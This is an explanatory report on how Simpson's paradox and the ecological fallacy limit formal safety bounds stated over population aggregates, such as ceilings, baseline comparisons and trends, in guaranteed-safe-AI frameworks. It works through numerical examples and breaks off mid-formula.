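# Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy in safety bounds stated over aggregates

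## What is a safety bound over aggregates?

A safety bound over aggregates is a guarantee that an aggregate, meaning a single number that summarises a whole population, will stay within a stated limit. The aggregate may be an average rate of harm, a yearly total or the direction of a trend. Since 2024 a group of AI researchers has argued that developers should prove quantitative bounds on harm before they deploy safety-critical AI systems. When such a system affects many people, the bound will often be on an aggregate.

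An overall rate or average can fall while the rate in every subgroup rises, because the sizes of the subgroups have shifted. This is Simpson's paradox. A pattern among group averages also may not hold for the people in the groups, and assuming that it does is the ecological fallacy. Proving a safety bound over an aggregate does not remove either problem, because the proof covers only the aggregate.

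### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers who try to provoke bad behaviour can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper proposes that developers instead supply a quantitative guarantee, built from three components.

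The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, written in chosen state variables. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It consists of one or more safety predicates, which are statements about the model's variables that must hold for the system to count as safe. The verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or at least a sound bound on the probability that it doesn't.

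An appendix to the paper defines this formally. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the system's next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set because some uncertainties can't be given defensible probabilities. A specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. For example, ψ could be the lowest probability, across all the distributions the model allows, that a region's rate of harm stays under some limit for ten years, with 0.999 to 1 as the permissible range.

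Everything here holds relative to the model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction: if the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proved guarantee should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 0.90. Aggregates cause a separate problem, which remains even when ε is zero and the model is right about every variable it contains.

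Two of the paper's requirements bear directly on safety bounds over aggregates. The first is that the model must describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, and must cover all future effects relevant to it. Both conditions depend on what someone chose to specify. If the specification concerns a regional average, a model containing only that average can satisfy the condition on detail. According to the paper, a more abstract state space may make some specifications easier to express, or proofs easier to find, but may also make predictions less accurate.

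The second requirement is that the specification encode "societal risk criteria", ideally ones that people have settled by collective deliberation. Such criteria tend to be aggregates. For example, the paper mentions the societal risk curve, which gives the yearly frequency of adverse events of each magnitude but doesn't show whom they may affect. The paper's simplest quantitative assessment also uses an aggregate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, the paper concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same operating conditions. That rate is an average over all the miles, so the rate on icy roads could be much higher if few of the miles were icy.

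The framework accepts specifications over individuals as well as over aggregates. One of its first examples of a specification is that a system never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed, which concerns each person separately. Whoever writes the specification chooses which kind to use.

### What became of the programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds this line of work mainly through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists £59 million in funding for the programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview with Dalrymple, announced that the agency had dropped a planned machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were acquiring the needed skills anyway. Ammann, the current programme director, added a second reason for the change in *Safeguarded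 AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026. International agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers" had come to look less likely. The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools, with cybersecurity as the first application, and runs to the end of 2027. Epidemiology and intervention modelling remain on its list of possible domains, though Ammann expects that verification of such scientific models may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness.

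The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that more than a hundred conference participants discussed, judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Work on formal guarantees has continued since. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal safety argument for an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Society's criteria for harm and acceptable risk may be lagging behind the mathematics. *Guardrails for growth*, a UK parliamentary report published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, places defining harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps.

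### Why a model of many people carries totals

Dalrymple and colleagues mention epidemic simulators as an example of world models that scientists already build by hand. Epidemics also show why a model might use aggregates. Suppose each of 1,000 people is susceptible to a disease, infectious or recovered. A model that tracks every person has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 478 digits. A model that tracks only how many people are in each condition has 501,501, few enough for a computer to list and check them all, which it could not do for the first model.

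The classic epidemic models take the second route. If X people are susceptible and Y are infectious in a population of N, the model's number of new infections per day is βXY/N, where β measures how readily the disease spreads through contacts. The formula ignores who these people are and where they live. More detailed simulators divide the population by age or place, and some follow simulated individuals, but their designers still have to decide how much detail to include.

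The difficulty of modelling human behaviour is another reason to use aggregates. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every combination. With two possible behaviours each, 1,000 people yield 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so anyone modelling a town has a strong reason to use totals or some other compression. A simpler reason is that health and accident data often reach the modeller as counts per district or per year.

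Compression is legitimate in itself, and a coarser model can even be a sound abstraction of a finer one, meaning it allows every behaviour the finer model can produce. But a predicate can only use variables the model contains. Once the modeller has merged two districts into one total, no predicate in that model can set a separate limit for either district.

### Three predicates over an aggregate

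Suppose an AI system allocates vaccine across a region of one million people, and let R be the number of severe cases per 1,000 residents per year. Three predicates illustrate what a safety specification might require of R.

- **Ceiling:** R ≤ 10. The rate stays at or below a fixed level.
- **Comparison with a baseline:** R₁ ≤ R₀, where R₁ is the rate with the system in use and R₀ the rate if it did nothing.
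- **Trend:** Rₜ₊₁ ≤ Rₜ for every year t. The rate never rises from one year to the next.

The ceiling needs one figure from the model and a limit from whoever sets the criteria, while the comparison needs two figures from the model, one of them for a course of events that never takes place. The comparison is a natural choice when people can't agree on an acceptable absolute level. Ammann gives a similar criterion as an example of a specification: an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing.

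Research on systems that learn as they operate also uses comparisons. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes safe policy improvement, a method that guarantees a new policy performs no worse than a baseline. The method keeps a set of world models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if the improvement holds in all of them. This test is demanding, but performance in this literature is usually an expected value, which is an average over outcomes.

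The trend predicate compares each year's figure with the previous year's. It and the second predicate are therefore both comparative, meaning that they require one aggregate to be no worse than another but don't limit how high the rate may be. If the region starts at 50 cases per 1,000 and stays there, it satisfies the trend predicate every year.

### Subgroups and the overall rate

To see what these predicates leave open, one has to divide the population. A partition is a division into subgroups that do not overlap and together cover everyone. Suppose subgroup g has n_g members, of whom h_g suffer the harm in a given year, and the whole population has n members. The subgroup's share of the population is w_g = n_g/n, and the list of all these shares is the population's composition. The subgroup rate is r_g = h_g/n_g. Adding up the harmed people and dividing by n gives the overall rate:

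R = Σ h_g / n = Σ (n_g/n)(h_g/n_g) = Σ w_g r_g

The shares add up to 1, so R is a weighted average of the subgroup rates and lies between the lowest and the highest of them. A change in either the rates or the shares can change R. A predicate over R alone therefore does not distinguish between a region where the illness rate fell in every group and one where the healthier groups now make up a larger share of the population.

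The same million residents can be partitioned by district, age, occupation or any combination of these, and the subgroup rates will differ between partitions. In the finest partition, each person is a subgroup of one, and r_g is that person's own probability of harm. So a claim about "every subgroup" has no definite meaning until someone names the partition.

### Two effects, running in opposite directions

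In Simpson's paradox, a difference or change that has the same direction in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined figures. This can happen because the groups being compared may contain the subgroups in different proportions. In the vaccine example, the severe-case rate could rise among both the young and the old while the regional rate falls, if the region had meanwhile gained many low-risk young residents.

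The ecological fallacy arises when someone draws conclusions about individuals from data about groups. "Ecological" here refers to data that describe whole groups, such as the residents of a district. For example, districts with higher vaccination rates might have more severe cases, perhaps because their residents are older. It would be a mistake to conclude from the district figures that vaccinated people are more likely to fall ill.

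Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy are related, and both can occur in one dataset, but they differ in what the analyst has to work with. In a case of Simpson's paradox, the analyst may already have the subgroup figures along with the overall rate, and checking them is enough to expose the conflict. In the ecological case, the analyst has the group averages but lacks the records that link each person's vaccination to that person's illness, and these links generally can't be recovered from the averages. Users of a world model that stores district averages have this second problem whenever they want to draw conclusions about individual residents.

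### Reversal and concealment

An aggregate bound can leave people unprotected even when Simpson's paradox does not occur.

A reversal is a change or difference between two situations that has one direction in every subgroup and the opposite direction in the aggregate. In symbols, with primes for the later or alternative situation, r′_g > r_g for every g while R′ < R.

Concealment occurs when a single aggregate bound holds but at least one subgroup exceeds it: R ≤ c, but r_g > c for at least one g. Suppose that 900,000 of the region's residents live in towns, with 6 severe cases per 1,000, and 100,000 live in villages, with 40 per 1,000. The towns have 5,400 cases and the villages 4,000, which makes 9,400 cases in a million people. The overall rate is therefore 9.4 per 1,000, below the ceiling of 10. A verifier could correctly prove that the ceiling holds, using an accurate model, even though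 the rate in the villages is four times the ceiling.

After a reversal, a reader who infers from the aggregate that the subgroups improved has the direction of change wrong for all of them. Under concealment, the reader may be right about most of the population, as with the towns here, and badly wrong about a small part of it. Concealment also occurs much more easily, because it needs only unequal subgroup rates and a limit that falls between the average and the worst of them, whereas a reversal also requires the composition to differ between the two situations.

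## How can a total improve while every subgroup worsens?

The overall rate falls despite rising subgroup rates when enough of the population shifts from high-risk subgroups to low-risk ones to outweigh the rises.

### A service with two groups of users

Suppose an online service has a million users, half of them low-risk and half high-risk. In one year it harms 1 in 1,000 of the low-risk users and 9 in 1,000 of the high-risk users. That is 500 low-risk users and 4,500 high-risk users, or 5,000 in all, so the overall rate R is 5 per 1,000.

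Some years later the service still has a million users, but 80% of them are now low-risk. The harm rates have risen to 1.5 per 1,000 for low-risk users and 11 per 1,000 for the others.

| | Low-risk users | High-risk users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier: number of users | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Earlier: harm rate per 1,000 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Earlier: people harmed | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
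| Later: number of users | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Later: harm rate per 1,000 | 1.5 | 11 | 3.4 |
| Later: people harmed | 1,200 | 2,200 | 3,400 |

The rate has risen by 50% for low-risk users and by 22% for high-risk users, yet R has fallen by 32%. If the groups had stayed equal in size, the service would have harmed 6,250 people at the new rates. But it now has 300,000 fewer high-risk users and 300,000 more low-risk ones. Replacing 1,000 high-risk users with low-risk ones reduces the number of people harmed by 9.5, so the full change reduces it by 2,850, to 3,400.

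A small shift toward low-risk users would not have lowered the overall rate. If the low-risk share is w, the later overall rate is 1.5w + 11(1 − w) = 11 − 9.5w, which is below 5 only when w is above 6/9.5, or about 63%. Even when the rate falls, the number of people harmed can rise if the service grows. At 3.4 per 1,000, it would pass the original 5,000 once the service had more than about 1.47 million users.

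The table doesn't show how the composition changed. Perhaps 300,000 high-risk users left and as many low-risk users joined, in which case nobody who stayed in the same group is any safer. Or perhaps 300,000 people moved from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, for example by using the service in a less dangerous way. Their own rate then fell from 9 to 1.5, even though both groups' rates rose. The provider could also cause the shift deliberately by discouraging high-risk users. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) describes the same temptation for hospitals, which can rise in a ranking by admitting less seriously ill patients.

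### Separating rates from composition

In 1955 the American demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the change in an overall rate into a part due to the subgroup rates and a part due to the composition. Each subgroup's contribution to the overall rate, w·r, changes by w′r′ − wr, and there are two obvious ways to split this:

w′r′ − wr = w(r′ − r) + r′(w′ − w)

w′r′ − wr = w′(r′ − r) + r(w′ − w)

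The upper line changes the rate first, at the old share, and then the share. The lower line changes the share first. Multiplying out the brackets shows that both are correct, but they divide the change differently. Summed over the online service's two groups, the rate and composition terms are +1.25 and −2.85 in the upper line, and +0.80 and −2.40 in the lower line. Both pairs add up to −1.6.

Kitagawa's decomposition takes the average of the two:

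R′ − R = Σ ½(w_g + w′_g)(r′_g − r_g) + Σ ½(r_g + r′_g)(w′_g − w_g)

The first sum is the rate term, in which each subgroup's change in rate counts in proportion to its average share. The other sum is the composition term, in which each change in share counts in proportion to the subgroup's average rate. For the online service they are:

- Rate term: 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 = **+1.025**
- Composition term: 1.25 × 0.3 + 10 × (−0.3) = **−2.625**

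Worsening rates added about one case per 1,000 users and the change in composition removed more than 2.5, so the total fell by 1.6, from 5 to 3.4.

Averaging is a convention, so the exact sizes of the two terms shouldn't carry too much weight. But if every subgroup's rate rises, the rate term is positive whichever shares the analyst uses, because shares are never negative. The total can then fall only if the composition term is negative and larger in magnitude, which requires the shares to change. An analyst needs each subgroup's share and rate to calculate either term, because the overall figures of 5 and 3.4 are not enough.

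### Simpson's table

The two situations can be two points in time, two treatments, two hospitals or two countries. The best-known early example, from a short 1951 paper by the British statistician Edward Simpson, compares patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't. Karl Pearson had pointed out the phenomenon in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, but it is named after Simpson.

The counts below are those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). They show recoveries, so a higher rate is better.

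| | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 4 of 7 (57.1%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44.4%) | 2 of 5 (40.0%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Among both men and women, treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients, by about 4.4 percentage points. The advantage disappears in the combined figures because men, who recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, made up 58% of the untreated patients but only 33% of the treated ones. Kitagawa's formula gives a rate term of +4.4 points in favour of treatment and a composition term of −4.4 points, which cancel exactly.

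*Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) recounts the general explanation that the statistician Colin Blyth gave in 1972, which is that the two overall rates are averages of the subgroup rates with different weights. Here men have a weight of 0.325 in the treated patients' average and 0.583 in the untreated patients' average.

In Simpson's table the difference disappears without changing direction, and the numbers are too small to be evidence about a real treatment. *Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (Linusson and Stamps, 2018) gives an example with larger numbers and a full reversal. When the US House of Representatives voted on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, 95% of northern Democrats and 85% of northern Republicans voted in favour, compared with 9% of southern Democrats and 0% of southern Republicans. Democrats supported the bill more strongly in both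 regions, but overall only 63% of them voted for it, against 80% of Republicans. Southerners, who mostly opposed the bill, made up 91 of the 243 Democrats and only 11 of the 172 Republicans.

### Covid-19 deaths in Italy and China

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Italy's case fatality rate (the share of confirmed cases that ended in death) was nearly twice China's. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compared Italian figures from 9 March 2020 with Chinese figures from 17 February. But Italy had the lower rate in every age group except the under-tens, among whom neither country had recorded a death.

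| Age | Fatality rate, Italy | Fatality rate, China | Share of cases, Italy | Share of cases, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10–19 | 0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 20–29 | 0% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 30–39 | 0% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 17.0% |
| 40–49 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 19.2% |
| 50–59 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 60–69 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 18.3% | 19.2% |
| 70–79 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 8.8% |
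| 80 and over | 13.2% | 14.8% | 19.1% | 3.2% |
| All ages | 4.4% | 2.3% | 100% | 100% |

People aged 70 or over accounted for 41% of Italy's confirmed cases and 12% of China's. Applying Kitagawa's formula to the underlying counts gives a rate term of −0.94 percentage points for Italy relative to China, and a composition term of +3.10. Their sum, 2.16 points, is the gap between the two overall rates.

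Some rows of the table are weak evidence. Italy had only 894 confirmed cases in people under 40, and at China's rates about two of them would have died, so Italy's count of zero deaths barely distinguishes the two countries. A bigger problem is that the figures cover only people who tested positive, and countries differed in whom they tested. The reported figures do contain a reversal, but they do not show that an Italian patient had a better chance of survival than a Chinese patient of the same age.

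The reversal did not last. Von Kügelgen and colleagues asked how China's overall rate would change if each age group had Italy's fatality rate while the age mix of cases stayed the same. The rate would have fallen at first but risen from about mid-March, around the time of reports that northern Italy's health system was close to collapse. By 26 May, 25.8% of Italy's confirmed cases aged 70 to 79 had died. They also calculated the effect of age mix by giving China the Italian mix and keeping Chinese fatality rates, and this effect stayed between 3 and 3.5 percentage points throughout. Anyone who followed only the overall rates would have seen Italy doing worse than China all along, and would have missed that the gap was at first due to age mix and later due mainly to higher death rates within age groups.

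The same researchers compared eleven countries and a cruise ship in all 132 ordered pairs. In 64 of them, the effect of the fatality rates and the effect of the age mix had opposite signs. There may be fewer than 64 reversals, because a reversal also requires the age effect to be the larger of the two, and the rate effect is an average that can hide differences between age groups. The result still suggests that overall rates were often a poor guide to how well countries were doing at each age.

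Age can distort ordinary death rates in the same way. Charpentier cites a 1986 study by the demographer Joel Cohen, in which Sweden had 9.29 deaths per 1,000 people and Costa Rica had 8.12. Sweden's rate was lower in every age group, but half of Costa Rica's inhabitants were under 20.

### Three grades of the effect

Statisticians use "Simpson's paradox" for several related effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three, stated here in terms of the change in each subgroup's rate, d_g = r′_g − r_g, and the change in the overall rate, D = R′ − R.

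- **Yule's association paradox:** d_g = 0 for every g, but D is not zero. The difference exists only in the aggregate.
- **Association reversal:** every d_g is zero or positive while D is zero or negative, or the other way round, and at least one of these figures is not zero. This definition includes Simpson's own table, where the overall difference disappears, as well as full reversals.
- **Amalgamation paradox:** D is larger than the largest d_g or smaller than the smallest. The aggregate change lies outside the range of the subgroup changes.

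Apart from some borderline ties, every case of Yule's paradox is also an association reversal, and every association reversal is also an amalgamation paradox. The online service can illustrate all three. In each row below, it starts with two groups of equal size, with rates of 1 and 9 per 1,000, and their shares then move to 80% and 20%. The rows differ only in the later rates.

| Effect | Later rates | Change, low-risk | Change, high-risk | Change in R |
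|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yule's association paradox | 1 and 9 | 0 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Association reversal | 1.5 and 11 | +0.5 | +2 | −1.6 |
| Amalgamation paradox without reversal | 0.9 and 8 | −0.1 | −1 | −2.68 |

The last row is easy to overlook because the overall rate and the subgroup rates all fall. The provider could truthfully announce that the rate of harm had fallen by more than half, from 5 to 2.32, even though it fell by only about a tenth within each group. To detect the exaggeration, one would have to check how much each subgroup improved, not only whether it did.

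### How often do reversals occur?

Pavlides and Perlman (2009) estimated how often a reversal would occur in a random table. Their simplest case has two treatments, two outcomes and two subgroups, like the men and women in Simpson's table, which makes eight cells. Hadjicostas proved that if every possible set of eight proportions adding up to 1 is equally likely, the probability of a reversal is exactly 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. Pavlides and Perlman also tried another standard assumption about how the proportions are distributed, and the probability stayed below 3% under both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

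The 1 in 60 figure counts all tables, including those in which the subgroups point in opposite directions. Under the uniform assumption, the subgroups point the same way half the time. So if an analyst already knows that both subgroups point the same way, the chance that the aggregate points the other way is 1 in 30.

Real populations are not random draws of this kind. A service may add low-risk users year after year, or doctors may reserve one treatment for the sickest patients, and such patterns can make reversals much more common than in random tables. Reversals can also be less common, for instance where the mix of subgroups hardly changes.

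A second reason for caution is that the estimate covers a single partition, while real datasets can be partitioned in many ways. An analyst who checked 100 partitions, each with a 1 in 60 chance of showing a reversal, would expect to find one or two. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) searched four datasets, trying different populations, comparisons and partitions. They found 3,880 cases of the paradox in census data on 48,842 people and 1,464,250 in health data on 253,681 people. In each dataset, between 20% and 48% of the cases were redundant, meaning they repeated another case using different variables.

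These counts show how many reversals a large table can contain, but not how frequent they are, because the paper does not report how many comparisons the search made. The definition also allows some ties, and many of the populations were small. To see which cases were robust, the researchers randomly changed the outcomes of 5% of the records, 10,000 times. Cases in larger populations were more likely to persist.

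Chance is a particular problem in survey data. *In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) looks for reversals in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. In one example, support for premarital sex falls slightly overall as confidence in the press declines, but rises slightly within each political group. Most of these relationships were not statistically significant, so a different sample might have shown the opposite. If the true trend is zero in each of three groups, sampling error alone will make all three point the same way a quarter of the time. Downey also reports a pattern over time with the same structure as the online service. Support for legal abortion had fallen at every level of education, at least under some conditions, while overall support had risen because more people had reached the higher levels.

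An analyst who is completely free to choose the partition can always produce a reversal. Percus and Percus (2008), in *The Inverse Simpson Paradox*, give a simple recipe for a case in which drug A has a lower recovery rate than drug B. The analyst puts some of the A patients who recovered in one set with B patients who had mixed outcomes, and puts the remaining A patients in another set with B patients who did not recover. Drug A then has a 100% recovery rate in the first set and drug B has a 0% recovery rate in the second, so A does better in both. This partition is artificial because nobody could assign patients to it before knowing the outcomes, but Percus and Percus also show how to construct less extreme splits that would look more plausible.

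Even a genuine reversal may disappear when the data are divided further. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) defines a version of the paradox in which the difference changes direction with each additional factor used to divide the data. A treatment could look harmful overall, beneficial when the analyst separates men from women, and harmful again when the analyst also divides them by age. The analyst cannot tell from the figures alone which comparison to believe, because that depends on what causes what.

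## Which safety predicates can be reversed, and which only conceal?

A reversal can occur only when a safety predicate compares two situations. A ceiling applies to a single aggregate, so it can only conceal a subgroup that exceeds the limit while the population as a whole stays within it. Comparative predicates allow both concealment and reversal. Predicates over medians or average exposure raise further problems because these figures relate to subgroups or to harm in a more complicated way than a mean harm rate does. Derivations and numerical examples without a named source are original to this report and use only the definitions already given.

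### Ceilings on a mean

Suppose a verifier has proved that the aggregate rate R is at most c. R is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, so if they were all above c, R would be too. At least one subgroup in any partition must therefore meet the limit.

It would be wrong to conclude that they all do. In the vaccine example, the region met its ceiling of 10 severe cases per 1,000 while the villages had 40. But the ceiling does put some limit on the villages, because they can't have more cases than the whole region:

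w_g r_g ≤ Σ w_h r_h = R ≤ c, and therefore r_g ≤ c/w_g

The first step drops the other subgroups' contributions, which are never negative. The villages have a tenth of the population, so their bound is 10/0.1 = 100 cases per 1,000. Without further information, c/w_g is the tightest possible bound, because all the harm might fall on one subgroup.

The bound weakens quickly as subgroups get smaller. For example, a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 permits 100 cases in a population of one million.

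| Subgroup's share | Members | Highest rate the ceiling allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | everyone |

A ceiling of 1 case in 10,000 permits 100 cases in a population of one million, and all of them could fall in one group. A group with 1% of the population could therefore have a rate of 1 in 100, a hundred times the ceiling. The ceiling gives no protection to a group with 0.01% of the population, because the 100 permitted cases could be its 100 members.

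In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same bound for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. One of their conditions for adopting a rewrite is that performance on tasks the agent already handled well changes by no more than δ on average. In a subset that makes up a fraction w of those tasks, the average change can be as large as δ/w. They measure performance on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound rules nothing out once w is below δ.

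The inequality can also be used to set the limit. To guarantee a rate of at most t in every group with a share of w or more, the overall ceiling must be w·t. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 in groups with a 1% share therefore requires an overall ceiling of 1 in a million. This is a demanding way to protect a small group, because the overall rate must be held a hundred times lower than the rate guaranteed to the group.

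The bound on a group's rate is tighter if we know a minimum rate for the rest of the population. If that minimum is m, then r_g ≤ (c − (1 − w_g)m)/w_g. With the ceiling c at 1 in 10,000 and m at 0.9 in 10,000, a group that makes up 1% of the population can have a rate of at most about 1 in 900, instead of 1 in 100, because harm to everyone else must account for most of the total that the ceiling allows.

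A ceiling also limits how many people can be in badly affected subgroups. Subgroups with rates of t or more can together make up at most c/t of the population, because otherwise they alone would push R above c. Under the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, at most 1% of people can belong to subgroups with a rate of 1 in 100 or higher, but the ceiling doesn't identify those subgroups.

A ceiling can't be reversed, but people may misread a change from failing to passing as evidence of progress. With a ceiling of 4 cases per 1,000, the online service with two groups of users would have failed at first, with a rate of 5, and passed later, with 3.4. Both results are correct, even though the service became more dangerous for both groups in between.

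### Ceilings on a total

A ceiling on the number of people harmed, H ≤ C, works much the same way. No subgroup can have more than C cases, so r_g ≤ C/n_g. In a population of one million, a limit of 100 cases is equivalent to a rate ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

The two ceilings stop being equivalent when the population grows. Suppose it doubles to two million while the villages stay at 10,000 residents.

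| | Limit of 100 cases | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest overall rate, before | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest overall rate, after | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Highest village rate, before | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Highest village rate, after | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |

The fixed total becomes stricter for the average resident but not for the villagers. The fixed rate becomes laxer for the villagers, because the region may now have 200 cases and all of them could be in the villages.

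The total number of cases can stay steady in a growing population while some people become less safe. Suppose a region's population doubles while its village population stays the same. The region has 100 cases both before and after the growth, but the number in the villages rises from 10 to 100. The overall rate has halved, and the village rate has risen tenfold.

Comparing totals across time is riskier than capping them. If a service shrinks from a million users to half a million while every group's rate of harm rises by 60%, total harm falls by 20%, even with the same mix of groups. Subgroup totals can't produce a reversal because they add up to the overall total. The conflict is between totals and rates, and which matters depends on whether the concern is the amount of harm or the risk each person faces.

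The societal risk curve that Dalrymple and colleagues mention amounts to a ceiling on the number of events at each magnitude. A curve might allow one accident per decade that injures 100 people or more. If every such accident happened near the same chemical plant, the plant's neighbours would bear all of that risk.

### Averages over possible runs

An average can also be taken over a system's possible runs, with each run corresponding to a person in a population. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety constraint for systems that learn by trial and reward. One of the most popular is a limit on the expected cumulative cost, which is the total cost of a run averaged over all runs.

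*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show how much such an average can hide. An agent can repeatedly take an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or it can stop. With a hard limit of 5 units of damage per run, the best policy takes the action exactly five times. With a limit of c on expected damage, the best policy takes the action with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. If c is 5, that probability is 5/6 and the average damage is 5, but about a third of runs exceed 5 and about 5% exceed 15.

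The joint chance constraint, also on Wachi and colleagues' list, limits the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any time during a run. Applied to people, it would limit the probability that anyone suffers the harm. If that probability is at most ε, then no individual's chance of suffering the harm can exceed ε.

Joint chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so researchers often replace them with a stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe events. This works because the probability of at least one event is never larger than the expected number. The same substitution works for people, but the limit on average risk must be very strict. To keep the chance of any case in a population of one million below 1 in 1,000, the average individual risk would have to be one in a billion. This is the c/w_g bound again, with each person as a subgroup of share one in a million.

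How much a bound on the probability of violating a specification protects individuals depends on the specification. The bound protects everyone if the specification is that nobody suffers the harm, but if it is that the regional rate stays below 10 per 1,000, even a violation probability of zero leaves the villages as exposed as before.

Computer scientists have a formal version of this distinction. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define a trace property as a set of acceptable runs, so each run passes or fails on its own. They show that some requirements can't take this form, such as a service level agreement that limits average response time, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. A requirement that no run harm anyone is a trace property, so a single harmful run shows that a system violates it, but one such run generally can't show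 that a system exceeds a ceiling on average harm.

### Comparisons, trends and rates per unit of exposure

The predicate R′ ≤ R can be reversed only if the two compositions differ. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) states when such a difference can produce a reversal. Applied to harm rates, if the rate has risen in every subgroup but the lowest later rate is below the highest earlier rate, some pair of compositions will make the overall rate fall. The online service meets this condition, with a lowest later rate of 1.5 per 1,000 and a highest earlier rate of 9.

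Very little about subgroups follows from R′ ≤ R alone. Since an average lies between its extremes,

min r′_g ≤ R′ ≤ R ≤ max r_g

which means only that the safest subgroup now is no worse off than the most endangered subgroup was before. The earlier rate also serves as a ceiling on the later one, so each later subgroup rate is at most R/w′_g.

A trend predicate compares each year with the last, so reversals can accumulate. Suppose the online service must never let its overall rate rise above the previous year's. It starts with a rate of 1 per 1,000 for low-risk users, 9 for high-risk users, and 5 overall. The low-risk rate could climb to 4.9 and the high-risk rate to 100, provided that the high-risk share shrank gradually to 0.1%. The overall rate would end at just under 5. Low-risk users would face almost five times their original risk and high-risk users eleven times theirs, without the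 overall rate rising in any year. However, the lowest subgroup rate can never exceed the starting overall rate.

US unemployment provides a real example of Simpson's paradox. The overall rate was lower in 2009 than in the recession of the early 1980s, yet the rate was higher among college graduates, people with some college education, high-school graduates and high-school dropouts. The statistician commented on Andrew Gelman's blog (2009) that press coverage wrongly implied that the comparisons within groups were real and the aggregate misleading. The overall rate correctly described the share of the workforce without a job, though it can't replace the group rates any more than they can replace it. College graduates of 1982 may also differ from those of 2009 in other ways, since many more people were going to college by 2009.

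Comparing a system with a baseline in the same population removes the difference in composition, as long as the system doesn't move people between subgroups. The overall rate then can't rise if the rate falls in every subgroup, but it can still conceal harm to some of them. For example, if an allocation system lowers the rate of severe illness by 2 per 1,000 for 90% of residents and raises it by 10 per 1,000 for the rest, the overall rate falls by 0.8 per 1,000.

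*Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) deals with changes that are beneficial on average but leave a substantial group worse off. Its measure of risk is the average effect among the worst-affected share α of the population. Nobody can observe this directly, because each person lives either with the change or without it. But average effects among people with the same recorded characteristics give a bound, because the worst-affected individuals do at least as badly as the worst-affected groups. A harmful average in those groups therefore shows that the change hurts some people.

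Cai and colleagues give a condition under which an average improvement does reach every large subgroup. Let μ be the mean improvement and σ its standard deviation, which measures how much the improvement varies. Every subgroup with a share of at least w₀ improves if

σ < μ√(w₀/(1 − w₀))

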